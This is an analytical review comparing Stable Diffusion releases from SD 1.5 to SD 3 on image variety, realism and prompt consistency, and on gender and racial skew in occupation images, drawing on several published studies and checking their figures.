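Comparing two releases at a single setting can mislead, because a higher guidance scale generally increases realism and prompt consistency but reduces variety. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) therefore tested each release at many settings in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. They compared SD 1.5, SD 2.1, SDXL without its refiner, and SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL distilled to generate images in far fewer steps. For the first three, they tried six guidance scales from 1.01 to 12.5. For all four, they also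 tried keeping only the top 10%, 20% or 50% of images by CLIPScore.

They then drew Pareto fronts. A setting is on the front if no other tested setting, from any model, beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. A release that never appears on the front is a poor choice for that pair of measures, because another release can do better on one without doing worse on the other.

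The team measured realism and variety in two ways. For the whole-set version, they generated one image for each of 30,000 MSCOCO captions and computed precision and recall. For the per-prompt version, they generated ten images for each of 5,000 captions and compared them using DreamSim, a similarity measure that follows human judgement more closely than Inception features do. In this version, variety is how little the ten images resemble each other, and realism is how closely each resembles the caption's real photograph. The team used the DSG score to measure prompt consistency in both versions. The table lists the releases on each front.

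| Pair of measures | Whole-set version | Per-prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and variety | SD 1.5, SD 2.1, SDXL | SD 1.5, SD 2.1, SDXL |
| Realism and variety | SD 1.5, SD 2.1, SDXL-Turbo | SD 1.5, SD 2.1, SDXL |
| Consistency and realism | Mostly SDXL and SDXL-Turbo | Mostly SDXL and SDXL-Turbo |

The older releases are at the high-variety end of the Pareto front, where SD 2.1 has the best recall and SD 1.5 the most varied images per prompt. SDXL is at the opposite end, with a DSG score for prompt consistency above 95%. Realism and consistency tend to rise together and to fall as variety rises. SDXL-Turbo has the highest precision, but it beats SD 2.1 only slightly and its images are much less varied. The pattern also held with CLIPScore in place of DSG, density and coverage in place of precision and recall, and the Vendi score in place of pairwise similarity.

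SDXL's realism is the exception to the overall pattern. SDXL is far from the Pareto front when precision is plotted against recall, but it has the highest realism of the four models on the per-prompt measure. Astolfi and colleagues suggest that SDXL without its refiner produces smooth surfaces that lack fine detail. The Inception features used for precision and recall are sensitive to such detail, while the DreamSim features used for the per-prompt measure depend more on what the picture shows. This explanation is consistent with SDXL's poor FID, which also uses Inception features.

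The per-prompt measure is also flawed, because it compares each generated image with the one photograph that the caption describes. A model can therefore score well simply by putting the right objects in the right places. SDXL's lead in "realism" on this measure may partly reflect its lead in prompt consistency. That would also explain why realism and prompt consistency correlate more strongly in the per-prompt version than in the whole-set version.

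Some of the older releases' variety is also of doubtful value, because failed images can differ greatly from each other. Astolfi and colleagues found that, at the settings with the most variety, the models tend to make noisy images, some of which are hard to connect with the prompt. But SD 1.5 and SD 2.1 are also on the middle of the Pareto front between consistency and variety, where consistency is higher, so failures are unlikely to account for their whole advantage in variety.

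### Objects from six world regions

A test on objects gave the first sign that newer releases might represent the world less well. In *DIG In*, Hall and colleagues prompted five image generators for everyday objects such as bags, cars and stoves. Some prompts named only the object, while others added a region ("car in Africa") or a country. For each model and prompt type, they generated about 29,000 images, with 180 for each combination of 27 objects and six regions. They compared these with GeoDE, a set of photographs that residents of Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia took of objects around them.

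When the prompt named only the object, scores differed little between regions. When it also named the region, precision and coverage were generally lower for Africa, West Asia and East Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Cars "in Africa" were almost always boxy off-road vehicles in a desert or rural landscape, which are rare in the GeoDE photographs. Prompts that named a country usually produced more varied images than prompts that named a region.

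SD 2.1 tended to score lower than SD 1.5 on both precision and coverage. The paper suggests that additional training on aesthetic images may have made SD 2.1's images less like ordinary photographs, and it concludes that improving image quality has reduced geographic representation. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because it comes largely from two neighbouring releases, and users in Podell and colleagues' test did not prefer the newer one. All images were 512 by 512 pixels, which could have disadvantaged SD 2.1, whose native size is 768 by 768.

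The choice of reference photographs matters here as much as it does for gender. Hall and colleagues repeated the test with DollarStreet, a collection whose photographers sought out poor and remote places. Adding the region to the prompt improved the scores for Africa when the images were compared with these photographs. The model's stereotype of Africa was closer to DollarStreet than to GeoDE, so stereotyped images raised the realism score with DollarStreet and lowered it with GeoDE.

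Astolfi and colleagues extended the GeoDE test to SDXL and SDXL-Turbo and varied the guidance scale. SD 1.5 was on every region's Pareto front for both pairs of measures that involve variety. SD 2.1 appeared much less often and was missing from Europe's front for consistency against recall. For consistency against per-prompt realism, SDXL-Turbo alone made up the fronts for Europe and Southeast Asia, although Astolfi and colleagues write in their summary that SD 1.5 is on every region's front for any pair of measures.

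SDXL did better for some of the regions that earlier models had served worst. It gave some of the best trade-offs between variety and consistency (whether the requested object appeared) for Africa, West Asia and Southeast Asia, and brought Africa's results closer to those of Europe and the Americas. SDXL-Turbo lost most of that gain. Regional differences in realism grew as settings moved from high variety towards high realism, and Africa and West Asia had the worst trade-offs between the two. Overall, newer releases narrowed the regional gaps in consistency and widened those in realism, while variety fell in all six regions.

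The results are more mixed than a general decline, since a release can become fairer between regions on one measure while becoming less fair on another. None of these results concern people, and a model that draws stereotyped objects, such as stoves, does not necessarily draw stereotyped people.

### Do later tests confirm the loss of variety?

Two later studies include SD 3 and define variety differently. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measures it one attribute at a time. A language model proposes attributes for a thing, such as the shape of a cookie or whether an umbrella is open. The image generator draws the thing 600 times from six prompts that leave the attributes unspecified, and GPT-4o identifies each attribute in the images. The score is the normalized entropy of GPT-4o's answers, so a higher score means more variety. The study covers 405 combinations of thing and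 attribute. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human labellers 90.2% of the time in a check on 1,000 images.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues use an indirect test. They generate 500 images for each of 200 object classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They then train an image classifier on these images and test it on real photographs. If a model draws every chair from the front against a plain wall, a classifier trained only on those images will miss many real chairs.

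The table shows both results alongside the votes for SDXL and its predecessors. An attribute has a dominant value if one value appears in at least 80% of images.

| Release | User votes | Attribute entropy | Attributes with one dominant value | Classifier accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 7.9% | 0.64 (SD 1.4) | 40% (SD 1.4) | 45.5% |
| SD 2.1 | 6.7% | 0.63 | 40% | 30.5% |
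| SDXL | 36.9% | 0.59 | 44% | 30.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo | Not tested | 0.52 | 50% | 10.3% |
| SD 3 | Not tested | 0.47 | 56% | 39.4% |

Attribute entropy falls with every major release, slightly at first and then sharply with SD 3. Classifier accuracy falls unevenly, although Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the decline as consistent. SD 3 ranks second, after SD 1.5, while SD 3.5 Large drops to 28.2%, compared with 73.0% for a classifier trained on real photographs.

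The studies disagree most about SD 3, for at least two possible reasons. Rassin and colleagues used each model's default software settings, while Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a low guidance scale of 2, which preserves variety. Classifier accuracy also depends on how much the images look like photographs. SDXL had both low density and low coverage, which the authors interpreted as a shift away from real images more than a narrowing to a few types of them. Its low accuracy may therefore reflect its style as much as a lack of variety.

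Among the 12 models that Rassin and colleagues tested, larger ones produced less varied images (a correlation of −0.7 between size and entropy). They do not claim that size is the cause, since the models also differ in data and architecture. Models that more often failed to draw the requested thing also scored as more varied, with a correlation of 0.8. As in the MSCOCO test, variety tended to be lower where prompt consistency was higher.

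### Fairness against CLIPScore

Bochernitsan and colleagues apply Pareto fronts directly to gender. They plot fairness, measured by the normalized entropy of apparent gender, against "utility", measured by CLIPScore. All images come from one prompt, "The face of a nurse". They generated 1,000 images at default settings with each of SD 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs. The last column of the table shows the published entropy converted back into a number of images.

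| Model at default settings | CLIPScore | Gender entropy | Images of the rarer gender per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.230 | 0.09 | About 11 |
| SDXL | 0.236 | 0.06 | About 7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |

SDXL looks less fair than SD 1.5, but the difference is about four images in a thousand, which could easily be chance. Both models showed nurses as almost entirely one gender. FLUX.1-dev differs more clearly from SD 1.5, since it produced no images of the rarer gender in this comparison. Across all the settings the team tried for FLUX.1-dev, its highest entropy was about 0.24, which means roughly 4 images in 100 showed the rarer gender.

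The CLIPScore axis does not measure fidelity. FLUX.1-dev has the lowest CLIPScore of the three, yet Bochernitsan and colleagues found its images visibly better. They also tested DeCoDi, a method that steers SDXL away from stereotypes during generation. It scored better than almost everything else, with an entropy of 0.76 at the same CLIPScore as plain SDXL and close to 1 at slightly lower CLIPScores, but many of its images were distorted or cartoonish. A nurse's face can score well on CLIPScore if it is recognisable, even when it is badly drawn.

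The paper proposes adding FID as a third axis. This would help little in comparing Stable Diffusion releases, because FID ranks SDXL below SD 1.5 even though human viewers clearly prefer SDXL. Viewers' votes or a learned preference score would be closer to what people mean by a better picture.

A second method in the test, Fair Diffusion, pushes SD 1.5 towards a mix of men and women, and its results were more encouraging. One setting scored higher than plain SD 1.5 on both entropy (0.946) and CLIPScore (0.234). That setting also used strong guidance, which usually improves agreement with the prompt by itself. Still, the result shows that images can have a balanced gender mix and match the prompt well, at least for nurses.

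### Low variety and demographic skew

Loss of variety may be a sign of growing skew. If a model's images of doctors become more alike, doctors from groups it rarely shows may disappear first. Rassin and colleagues found that for the prompt "a princess at a children's party", the range of ethnicities, dresses and backgrounds narrowed from SD 1.4 to FLUX.1-dev, until every princess was white.

But images can become more alike in ways that have nothing to do with gender. Suppose an older model generates doctors in four settings (a ward, an office, a laboratory and a street) equally often, and 80% of the doctors in each setting are men. Here, variety means the chance that two random images differ in gender, setting or both. The table compares this model with three hypothetical successors.

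| Model | Settings | Male share | Variety | Gender MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Successor that draws only wards | 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Successor that draws only men | 4 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Successor that draws only wards, with equal shares | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The successor that draws only wards loses most of its variety but keeps the same gender mix. The one that draws only men loses very little variety, because the settings still differ. The last one has less variety than the older model and no gender skew.

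Skew can also grow without any loss of recall or coverage. Coverage depends on whether each real image has at least one generated image near it, not on how many it has. If a model goes from generating 50% women to 5%, a sample of 10,000 images still contains 500 women. Those images may be enough to match nearly all the real photographs of women in the reference set, so coverage would barely change while the MAD rose from 0 to 0.45.

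A single score for variety hides all of this. *T-DIG* (2026) notes that most work on image generators still uses one, despite an old point from psychology that any two things are similar in some respect. Rassin and colleagues tested whether such scores track individual attributes. For 50 combinations of thing and attribute, they measured how far the mix of values in generated images was from the mix in matching training images, then compared that distance with FID and recall. No correlation exceeded 0.2 in absolute value. The test covered only SD 1.1, SD 1.4 and SD 2.1, and its sets of 115 images were small enough for noise to weaken any correlation. Even so, it gives little reason to infer the gender mix from recall. The same study also asked about gender in each image, and found that 99.6% of SDXL's detectives were men.

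## Gender in occupation images from SD 1.5 to SD 3

Low variety in a model's images doesn't reliably indicate their gender mix, so testing whether newer releases are more skewed requires counting men and women. Two research groups have done this for three or more releases, using the same prompts for each release. Both found that SDXL produces more images of men than SD 1.5. They differ on the size of the increase and the results for some jobs, and only one tested SD 3.

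### Early comparisons of versions 1 and 2

Researchers first disagreed about SD 2. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues prompted SD 1.4, SD 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 professions. To avoid assigning a gender to each generated person, they had a model caption the images and counted words in the captions. Of the captions with a gendered word, 62% mentioned a man for SD 1.4 and 67% for SD 2.

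They also made 2,040 reference images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and grouped these into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then assigned each profession image to the cluster it most resembled. The table gives the percentage of profession images assigned to clusters where "woman" was one of the main prompt words. Each row covers a fifth of the professions, ranked by the percentage of their US workers who are women.

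| Professions | Women in the workforce | SD 1.4 | SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 |

SD 2 produced fewer women in every group, though the difference in the second group is within the margin of error. The largest drop was in professions where men and women are about equally common. In the professions with the most women, the drop brought SD 2's images closer to an equal split. Averaged over the five groups, the share of women fell by 5 points, but the distance from 50% rose only from about 26 to 28 points.

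In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) concluded that SD 2.1 was less biased than SD 1.5. They used existing images of, for example, Christians and Muslims, rather than generated ones, and measured how much pleasant or unpleasant words helped the denoising network estimate the noise added to them. The average strength of the association, where 0 means no bias, was 0.79 for SD 1.5 and 0.65 for SD 2.1.

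Krojer and colleagues noted that Luccioni and colleagues had found the opposite, and wrote that the question needed more work. But the two results are compatible, because Krojer and colleagues tested for bias in religion, nationality and sexual orientation, but not gender. They also used version 2.1, and suggest that their result may have been affected by Stability AI's loosening of the adult-content filter for that version.

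Two other comparisons did examine gender, and neither found a clear increase. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) wrote prompts in sets of three that differed only in a word such as "person", "woman" or "man". In SD 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, the images for "person" looked more like those for "man" than those for "woman". They measured similarity in several ways, and the gap changed little from version to version. With the CLIP image encoder, for example, it was 0.014, 0.020 and 0.015 respectively.

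*TIBET*, a method described in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), uses a similar comparison for 11 occupations. For SD 1.5, the average association was 0.56 with the male version of the prompt and 0.44 with the female version. For SD 2.1, the averages were closer to even, at 0.52 and 0.48, but skews in opposite directions partly cancel in this measure. SD 1.5, for example, drew mostly women as librarians and elementary school teachers and mostly men in most of the other jobs.

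### Ten occupations in three releases

*Image-Perfect Imperfections*, by Wu and colleagues, was the first direct comparison of this kind to include SDXL. They generated 50 images per prompt with each of SD 1.5, SD 2.1 and SDXL without its refiner. Ten prompts named an occupation and ten used other descriptions of a person, such as "emotional person" or "thug". Two classifiers labelled the 3,000 images, and people settled the disagreements. The paper gives the prompt wording as "a photo of the face of" in one place and "a photo of" in another, so it is unclear whether the prompts specified faces.

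The table shows the male share for each occupation, calculated from the published shares of the dominant gender. The last column shows how the MAD changed from SD 1.5 to SDXL.

| Occupation | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | Change in MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 55.1% | 71.7% | 100% | +0.449 |
| Pilot | 84.4% | 100% | 100% | +0.156 |
| Chef | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% | +0.100 |
| Taxi driver | 95.6% | 100% | 100% | +0.044 |
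| CEO | 98.0% | 90.7% | 100% | +0.020 |
| Firefighter | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | +0.020 |
| Flight attendant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Housekeeper | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Software developer | 98.0% | 100% | 92.3% | −0.057 |
| **Mean male share** | 62.1% | 65.6% | 69.4% | |
| **Mean MAD** | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.490 | +0.073 |

The mean MAD rose with each release and ended close to its maximum of 0.5. Wu and colleagues emphasise that SDXL generated images of only one gender for eight of the ten occupations, while SD 1.5 did so for two. That count exaggerates the change, because two of the six additional occupations differ by only about one image each. SD 1.5 generated about one woman in 50 images of firefighters and about one in 50 of CEOs, and SDXL generated none.

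"Cook" went from an almost even split to all men, which accounts for 61% of the rise in the mean. Pilot and chef account for most of the rest. The changes for cook and pilot are too large to be chance. The change for chef, from five women in 50 images to none, is less certain, because a gap that large would occur in about one in 18 comparisons even if the two models were identical. Software developer is the only job that moved towards an equal split, and its percentages are consistent with a total of only 39 usable SDXL images, three of them showing women.

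Without cook, the mean MAD for the other nine jobs rises from 0.458 to 0.483 to 0.489. The total rise is 0.031, compared with 0.073 when cook is included, and four-fifths of it occurs between SD 1.5 and SD 2.1. This matters for the claim about fidelity because most of the added skew in these nine jobs came before users preferred the newer images. In Podell and colleagues' test, users preferred SDXL by a wide margin but did not prefer SD 2.1 to SD 1.5.

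Wu and colleagues report better image quality with each release, but they used LPIPS and two lesser-known measures of how closely one picture matches another, which don't measure how much viewers like an image. They used the scores to explain why detectors of fake images failed on newer releases, and did not relate the scores to gender.

Cook is also an awkward job to depend on, because its gender mix varies greatly with the wording of the prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted SD 1.5 with "a photo of the face of", "a portrait photo of", "a photo of … smiling" and "a photo of … at work", the female share of cooks ranged from 16% to 75%. Wu and colleagues' figure for SD 1.5, 45%, is near the middle of that range and so gives a MAD close to zero. If SDXL had drawn only men under any wording, a prompt from either end of the range would have cut the rise in the ten-job mean from 0.073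 to about 0.044 or 0.053. The mean would still rise, but the wording for a single job changes the size of the rise by up to two-fifths.

The ten descriptions of people do not show a steady increase. Their mean gender MAD went from 0.391 to 0.357 to 0.411. The small net rise from SD 1.5 to SDXL conceals large changes that nearly cancel:

| Prompt | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exotic person | 73% women | 51% men | 98% women |
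| Person stealing | 67% men | 87% men | 92% men |
| Emotional person | 87% women | 82% men | 66% women |
| Poor person | 90% men | 81% men | 74% men |
| Attractive person | 82% women | 63% women | 81% women |

From SD 1.5 to SDXL, the first two became more one-sided, the next two became less one-sided, and the last was as one-sided in SDXL as in SD 1.5. SD 2.1 reversed the stereotype of the emotional woman, and SDXL partly restored it. The other five prompts, among them "terrorist" and "person cleaning", were entirely or almost entirely one-sided in all three releases. Wu and colleagues concluded that gender bias grew with each update, which therefore holds for their occupations but not for these prompts.

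### Twenty occupations in four releases

Gupta and Brown tested more jobs, more phrasings and one more release. They chose ten occupations in which US workers have historically been mostly men and ten in which they have been mostly women. For each occupation they used five phrasings, including "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a", and made 20 images per phrasing with each of SD 1.5, SD 2.1, SDXL and SD 3 Medium. They generated all 8,000 images with a guidance scale of 7.5 and 30 denoising steps, and used DeepFace to label gender.

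The amplification gaps, stereotype scores and overall male shares in the table come from Gupta and Brown, as do the SDXL and SD 3 male shares for female-coded jobs. The other entries are calculated from these numbers and may be off by a few tenths.

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male share, all jobs | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Male share, male-coded jobs | 94% | 96% | 96.5% | 95% |
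| Male share, female-coded jobs | 60% | 59% | 65.5% | 45.2% |
| Mean stereotype score | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Mean amplification gap, all jobs | −27.1 | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| Mean amplification gap, female-coded jobs | −41.1 | −39.8 | −45.9 | −26.0 |

SDXL has the highest male share, the highest stereotype score and the widest gap between its images and the workforce. Gupta and Brown call this a "deployment gap" because many people use a version that is more skewed than the versions just before and after it. The differences are modest, though. Cramér's V is 0.004 between SD 1.5 and SD 2.1, 0.050 between SD 1.5 and SDXL, and 0.126 between SDXL and SD 3 Medium, and only the last is large enough to count as a small effect.

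The amplification gap adds no separate evidence to the comparison between releases, because the workforce figures are the same for every release. They average about 50% women over the 20 jobs, so the mean gap is the female share in the images minus a constant, and it changes only when the male share does. The gap is more informative for single jobs. Women make up 82% of social workers in the workforce data but 22% in SD 2.1's images. For hair stylists, the workforce figure is 92% and SDXL's is 31%.

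SD 3 Medium's male share is 7 points lower than SD 1.5's, but its stereotype score is practically the same, because the male share fell mostly in female-coded jobs. Teachers went from 76–83% male in the earlier releases to 45%, and social workers from 71–80% to 45%. SD 3 drew a majority of women in seven of the ten female-coded jobs, compared with two to four in the earlier releases. Male-coded jobs changed little, though pilots became more male, at 98% compared with 80–88% in the earlier releases.

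If a job goes from 65% men to 35% men, the overall male share falls, but the job is still 15 points from an equal split. Since men dominated the male-coded jobs throughout, the published averages imply that the female-coded jobs were on average about 14 points from an equal split in SD 1.5 and 13 in SD 3 Medium. SD 3 is therefore closer to the real workforce and to equal numbers of men and women overall, but the typical occupation is about as far from an equal split as it was in SD 1.5.

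From SD 1.5 to SD 2.1, by contrast, the male share stayed the same while the stereotype score rose by 2.6 points. Gupta and Brown describe these two releases as statistically indistinguishable, but they tested only the pooled male share, so individual jobs may still differ. They give no margin of error for the stereotype scores, but a rough calculation that treats all images as independent puts it at about 2 points for a difference between two releases. By that standard, SD 2.1 and SDXL both score higher than SD 1.5 but are too close to each other to rank. Allowing for the shared phrasings would widen the margin, and even the gap between SD 1.5 and SDXL could then be close to what chance would produce.

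### Growing sensitivity to phrasing

Gupta and Brown measure prompt sensitivity as the standard deviation of a job's male share across the phrasings. It averages 9.6 points for SD 1.5, 12.0 for both SD 2.1 and SDXL, and 13.3 for SD 3 Medium. The female-coded jobs varied more than the male-coded ones in every release.

Because many of the jobs are far from evenly split, chance alone would produce only about 7 points in each of the four releases. That amount barely changes between releases, so it does not explain the increase. But the paper gives no margin of error for the index, and an average over 20 jobs could easily be off by a point or more.

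If the increase is real, a test that uses one phrasing per job, as Wu and colleagues' did, is less reliable for newer models. They held the wording fixed, so the changes they report did occur for that wording. But another prompt might have given a different trend, particularly for jobs like cook that are not strongly tied to one gender.

### Problems with the four-release test

Gupta and Brown used a better range of jobs and phrasings than Wu and colleagues, but had weaker control over the pictures and labels. They generated all their images at 512 by 512 pixels on a consumer graphics card. That is the native size of SD 1.5 and of the SD 2.1 variant they used, but SDXL and SD 3 Medium are designed for about 1024 by 1024. SDXL also takes the image size as an input, so a smaller size may affect the content of its images as well as their sharpness.

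The two releases that generated images at their native size had almost the same male share. SDXL and SD 3 generated images below their native size, and their male shares differed from the others. Resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because SDXL shifted towards men and SD 3 towards women. However, the smaller images lack the quality that made people prefer SDXL, so the test is less useful for deciding whether better images come with more skew. The paper discusses resolution only in connection with a side test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1.

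DeepFace returned a label whether or not there was a face, so the paper's report that it detected faces in all images does not show that every image contained one. One author checked 50 images, but these would include only two or three from any one job, too few to reveal a problem with that job.

The text also gives an incorrect confidence interval. Across all four releases, 76.4% of the images show men, and the 95% interval for 8,000 images should be about 75.5% to 77.3%. The printed interval is 75.1% to 78.7%, which is not centred on 76.4% and has the width expected for 2,000 images. The error makes the estimate look less precise than it is, so it does not weaken the conclusion.

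A more misleading error is the paper's claim that six female-coded occupations are clearly majority male in all four releases. Its figures support this only for cleaners. Teachers and social workers were 45% male in SD 3, and librarians were only 33% male in one release. The lowest male shares for florists and hair stylists, 51% and 52%, are within the margin of error of an even split. It is also doubtful that cleaners count as female-coded, since the paper's workforce figure for them is 46% women.

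### Did a third of the nurses really look like men?

The two studies cover a few of the same jobs and agree reasonably well on most of them. The table compares their male shares. Gupta and Brown give only a range for pilots in the three releases.

| Occupation | Study | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | Wu and colleagues | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| | Gupta and Brown | 98% | 94% | 98% |
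| Software developer | Wu and colleagues | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Programmer | Gupta and Brown | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Pilot | Wu and colleagues | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| | Gupta and Brown | 80–88% | 80–88% | 80–88% |
| Nurse | Wu and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Gupta and Brown | 35% | 41% | 40% |

The results for nurses cannot be reconciled as they stand. Gupta and Brown also report 42% for SD 3 Medium. They do not cite Wu and colleagues, so they do not explain the contradiction.

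Chance can't explain the difference between the studies, since a model that draws 35% men would almost never produce 50 women in a row. Nor can resolution for SD 1.5, which ran at its native size. Phrasing is a more plausible explanation, but Seshadri and colleagues found that 100% of SD 1.5's nurses were women under all four of their phrasings, which included a portrait and a nurse at work. Three of Gupta and Brown's five phrasings are close to wordings that gave only women in the other two studies. If those three had produced no men, the other two would have had to average 88% men for the overall figure to reach 35%.

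Other evidence also suggests that nearly all the nurses were women. In the test by Bochernitsan and colleagues, about 1% of the nurses from SD 1.5 and SDXL were of the less common gender. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), human labellers found no male nurses in SDXL's images.

The labels are therefore the most likely cause. If all the nurses were women, DeepFace labelled 65% of them as women in SD 1.5, 59% in SD 2.1, 60% in SDXL and 58% in SD 3. Such low rates are plausible, since DeepFace correctly labelled only 51% of the women in Doh and colleagues' portraits from SD 2.1. A mask or a distant figure may lower the rate further.

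The results for pilots show that labelling errors are not the only difference between the studies. DeepFace rarely mistakes a man for a woman in a clear portrait, yet Gupta and Brown report 12–20% female pilots in SD 2.1 and SDXL, where Wu and colleagues found none. Some of the five phrasings may produce female pilots, or some images may show a cockpit or a helmet without a usable face, which would make their labels arbitrary.

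Gupta and Brown's figures for women are probably unreliable for jobs other than nursing too. In the professions where women make up 87% of the workforce, Luccioni and colleagues placed 83% of SD 1.4's pictures in clusters associated with women. Women make up a similar share of the workforce in Gupta and Brown's female-coded jobs, 81% on average, but they labeled only about 40% of SD 1.5's pictures as showing women. SD 1.4 and 1.5 are closely related, so a 40-point difference between them is implausible. The finding that Stable Diffusion produces mostly pictures of men even for traditionally female jobs is therefore doubtful.

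### What labelling errors would do to the trend

The order of the releases is reliable only if DeepFace's error rates stayed the same across them. In the nurse images, the apparent recognition rate hardly changes from SD 2.1 to SD 3, which suggests that they did. But in Doh and colleagues' portraits, DeepFace recognised far more of the women from SD 3.5 Medium, a close relative of SD 3 Medium, than from SD 2.1.

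Whether SD 3 Medium draws more women than SD 2.1 depends on which of these rates is used. Gupta and Brown measured 22.7% women for SD 2.1 and 29.9% for SD 3 Medium. Correcting with the rates from the nurses raises the shares to about 38% and 52%, a larger improvement than reported. Correcting with the rates from the portraits raises them to 44% and 39%, which puts SD 3 Medium below SD 2.1.

Neither correction is safe to use. Applying the nurses' rate would put women at 103% of the people in SD 3's female-coded jobs other than cleaner, which is impossible, so DeepFace must recognise women better in some jobs than in others. Both corrections also imply more errors than the two the author found among 50 images. Finding out whether SD 3 reversed the trend would require relabelling the original pictures with a more accurate classifier, but the authors have not released them. They did publish the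 code and settings, so another team could regenerate the set.

### Where the two studies agree

With Wu and colleagues' MADs converted to stereotype scores, the two trends can be compared directly:

| Mean stereotype score | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ten jobs | 41.7 | 45.6 | 49.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, without cook | 45.8 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Gupta and Brown, twenty jobs | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 |

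The two studies report different levels of skew because they chose different jobs and probably because they used different labels. With cook excluded, the increases from SD 1.5 to SDXL are similar, at 3.1 points in one study and 3.6 in the other, and most of the increase came with SD 2.1. The close match is partly luck, because the estimates have margins of error and many of the jobs in Wu and colleagues' study had already reached maximum skew. Still, both studies found a small increase in skew by SDXL despite using different prompts and labels.

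The male share of images rose by 7 points from SD 1.5 to SDXL for Wu and colleagues' occupations and by 4 points for Gupta and Brown's. The two studies' results differ more for SD 2.1, where Wu and colleagues found about half of their increase and Gupta and Brown found none. Luccioni and colleagues' results for SD 1.4 and SD 2 are closer to Wu and colleagues'.

A third comparison of SD 1.5 and SDXL contradicts both studies. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts for 179 occupations as well as personal characteristics and social relations, and compared the people in the pictures with US workforce or world population figures. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SDXL scored 89.3 and SD 1.5 scored 86.6, so the newer release was less biased by this measure. However, even a very skewed model can score high on this scale. A model that drew only men would still score about 85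 if the reference were an even split.

This score combines sex, race and age, so it does not isolate gender in occupations. But Luo and colleagues also describe the newer models as relatively balanced by sex and SD 1.5 as the exception. For the prompt "an attractive person", the female share fell from 90% in SD 1.5 to 69% in SDXL, while Wu and colleagues found no change for nearly the same words. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the difference, since the classifier in *BiasIG* identified the sex correctly in all 1,000 test images. *BiasIG* also covers a much wider range of occupations than the other two studies, so the increase they found may not extend to occupations in general.

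There is less evidence for SD 3. *BAFIS* (2026) reports a combined gender MAD of 0.381 for SD 3 Medium, slightly above the 0.362 that an earlier study recorded for "Stable Diffusion". Those numbers come from separate experiments, and the difference is too small to show a change between releases.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, with 200 images for each of 575 occupations. Their software located the people in each picture, then labelled the gender of each cropped figure. The team discarded pictures with no clear gender or with both men and women, which left about 94% of the occupation pictures for SD 3 Medium. Missing people are therefore rare with ordinary job prompts, although a visible figure may not show a face that DeepFace could use.

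Girrbach and colleagues found similar gender ratios in SD 3 Medium and both sizes of SD 3.5, with more men than women overall. They did not test SDXL or any older version, so only Gupta and Brown's labels support the claim that SD 3 generates fewer men than earlier versions.

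## Race, nationality and other attributes across the releases

Gender skew rises from SD 1.5 to SDXL, but average racial skew is about the same in both releases. However, some negative stereotypes moved from one minority to another, and SDXL draws people with a narrower range of skin tones. For religion, nationality and sexuality, the main comparison only goes up to SD 2.1, which was less skewed than SD 1.5.

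### Racial skew in the same images

Wu and colleagues labelled race in the images they had used to measure gender. The first two rows of the table give their average MADs, for which the maximum is 0.278. The other two rows, calculated from their published percentages, give the largest group's share for each prompt, averaged across prompts.

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean race MAD, ten occupations | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.166 |
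| Mean race MAD, ten descriptions of people | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.154 |
| Largest group's share, occupations | 69% | 79% | 70% |
| Largest group's share, descriptions | 70% | 64% | 63% |

For occupations, racial skew rose with SD 2.1 and fell back with SDXL, while average gender skew in the same jobs rose with both releases. SD 2.1 drew far more White people in some jobs. For example, 91% of its CEOs were White, compared with 55% in SD 1.5 and 60% in SDXL. For descriptions such as "thug" and "attractive person", racial skew fell slightly.

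The published MADs contain errors. SD 1.5 drew every software developer as White, which should give 0.278, but the table has 0.250. Most of the other occupation values are also too low for the published shares, usually by about 0.03. The value for "seductive person" in SD 2.1 is printed as 0.500, which is above the maximum, while the column's average fits a value of about 0.24. These errors probably don't change the comparison, because the low values occur in all three releases and the largest group's share follows the same pattern.

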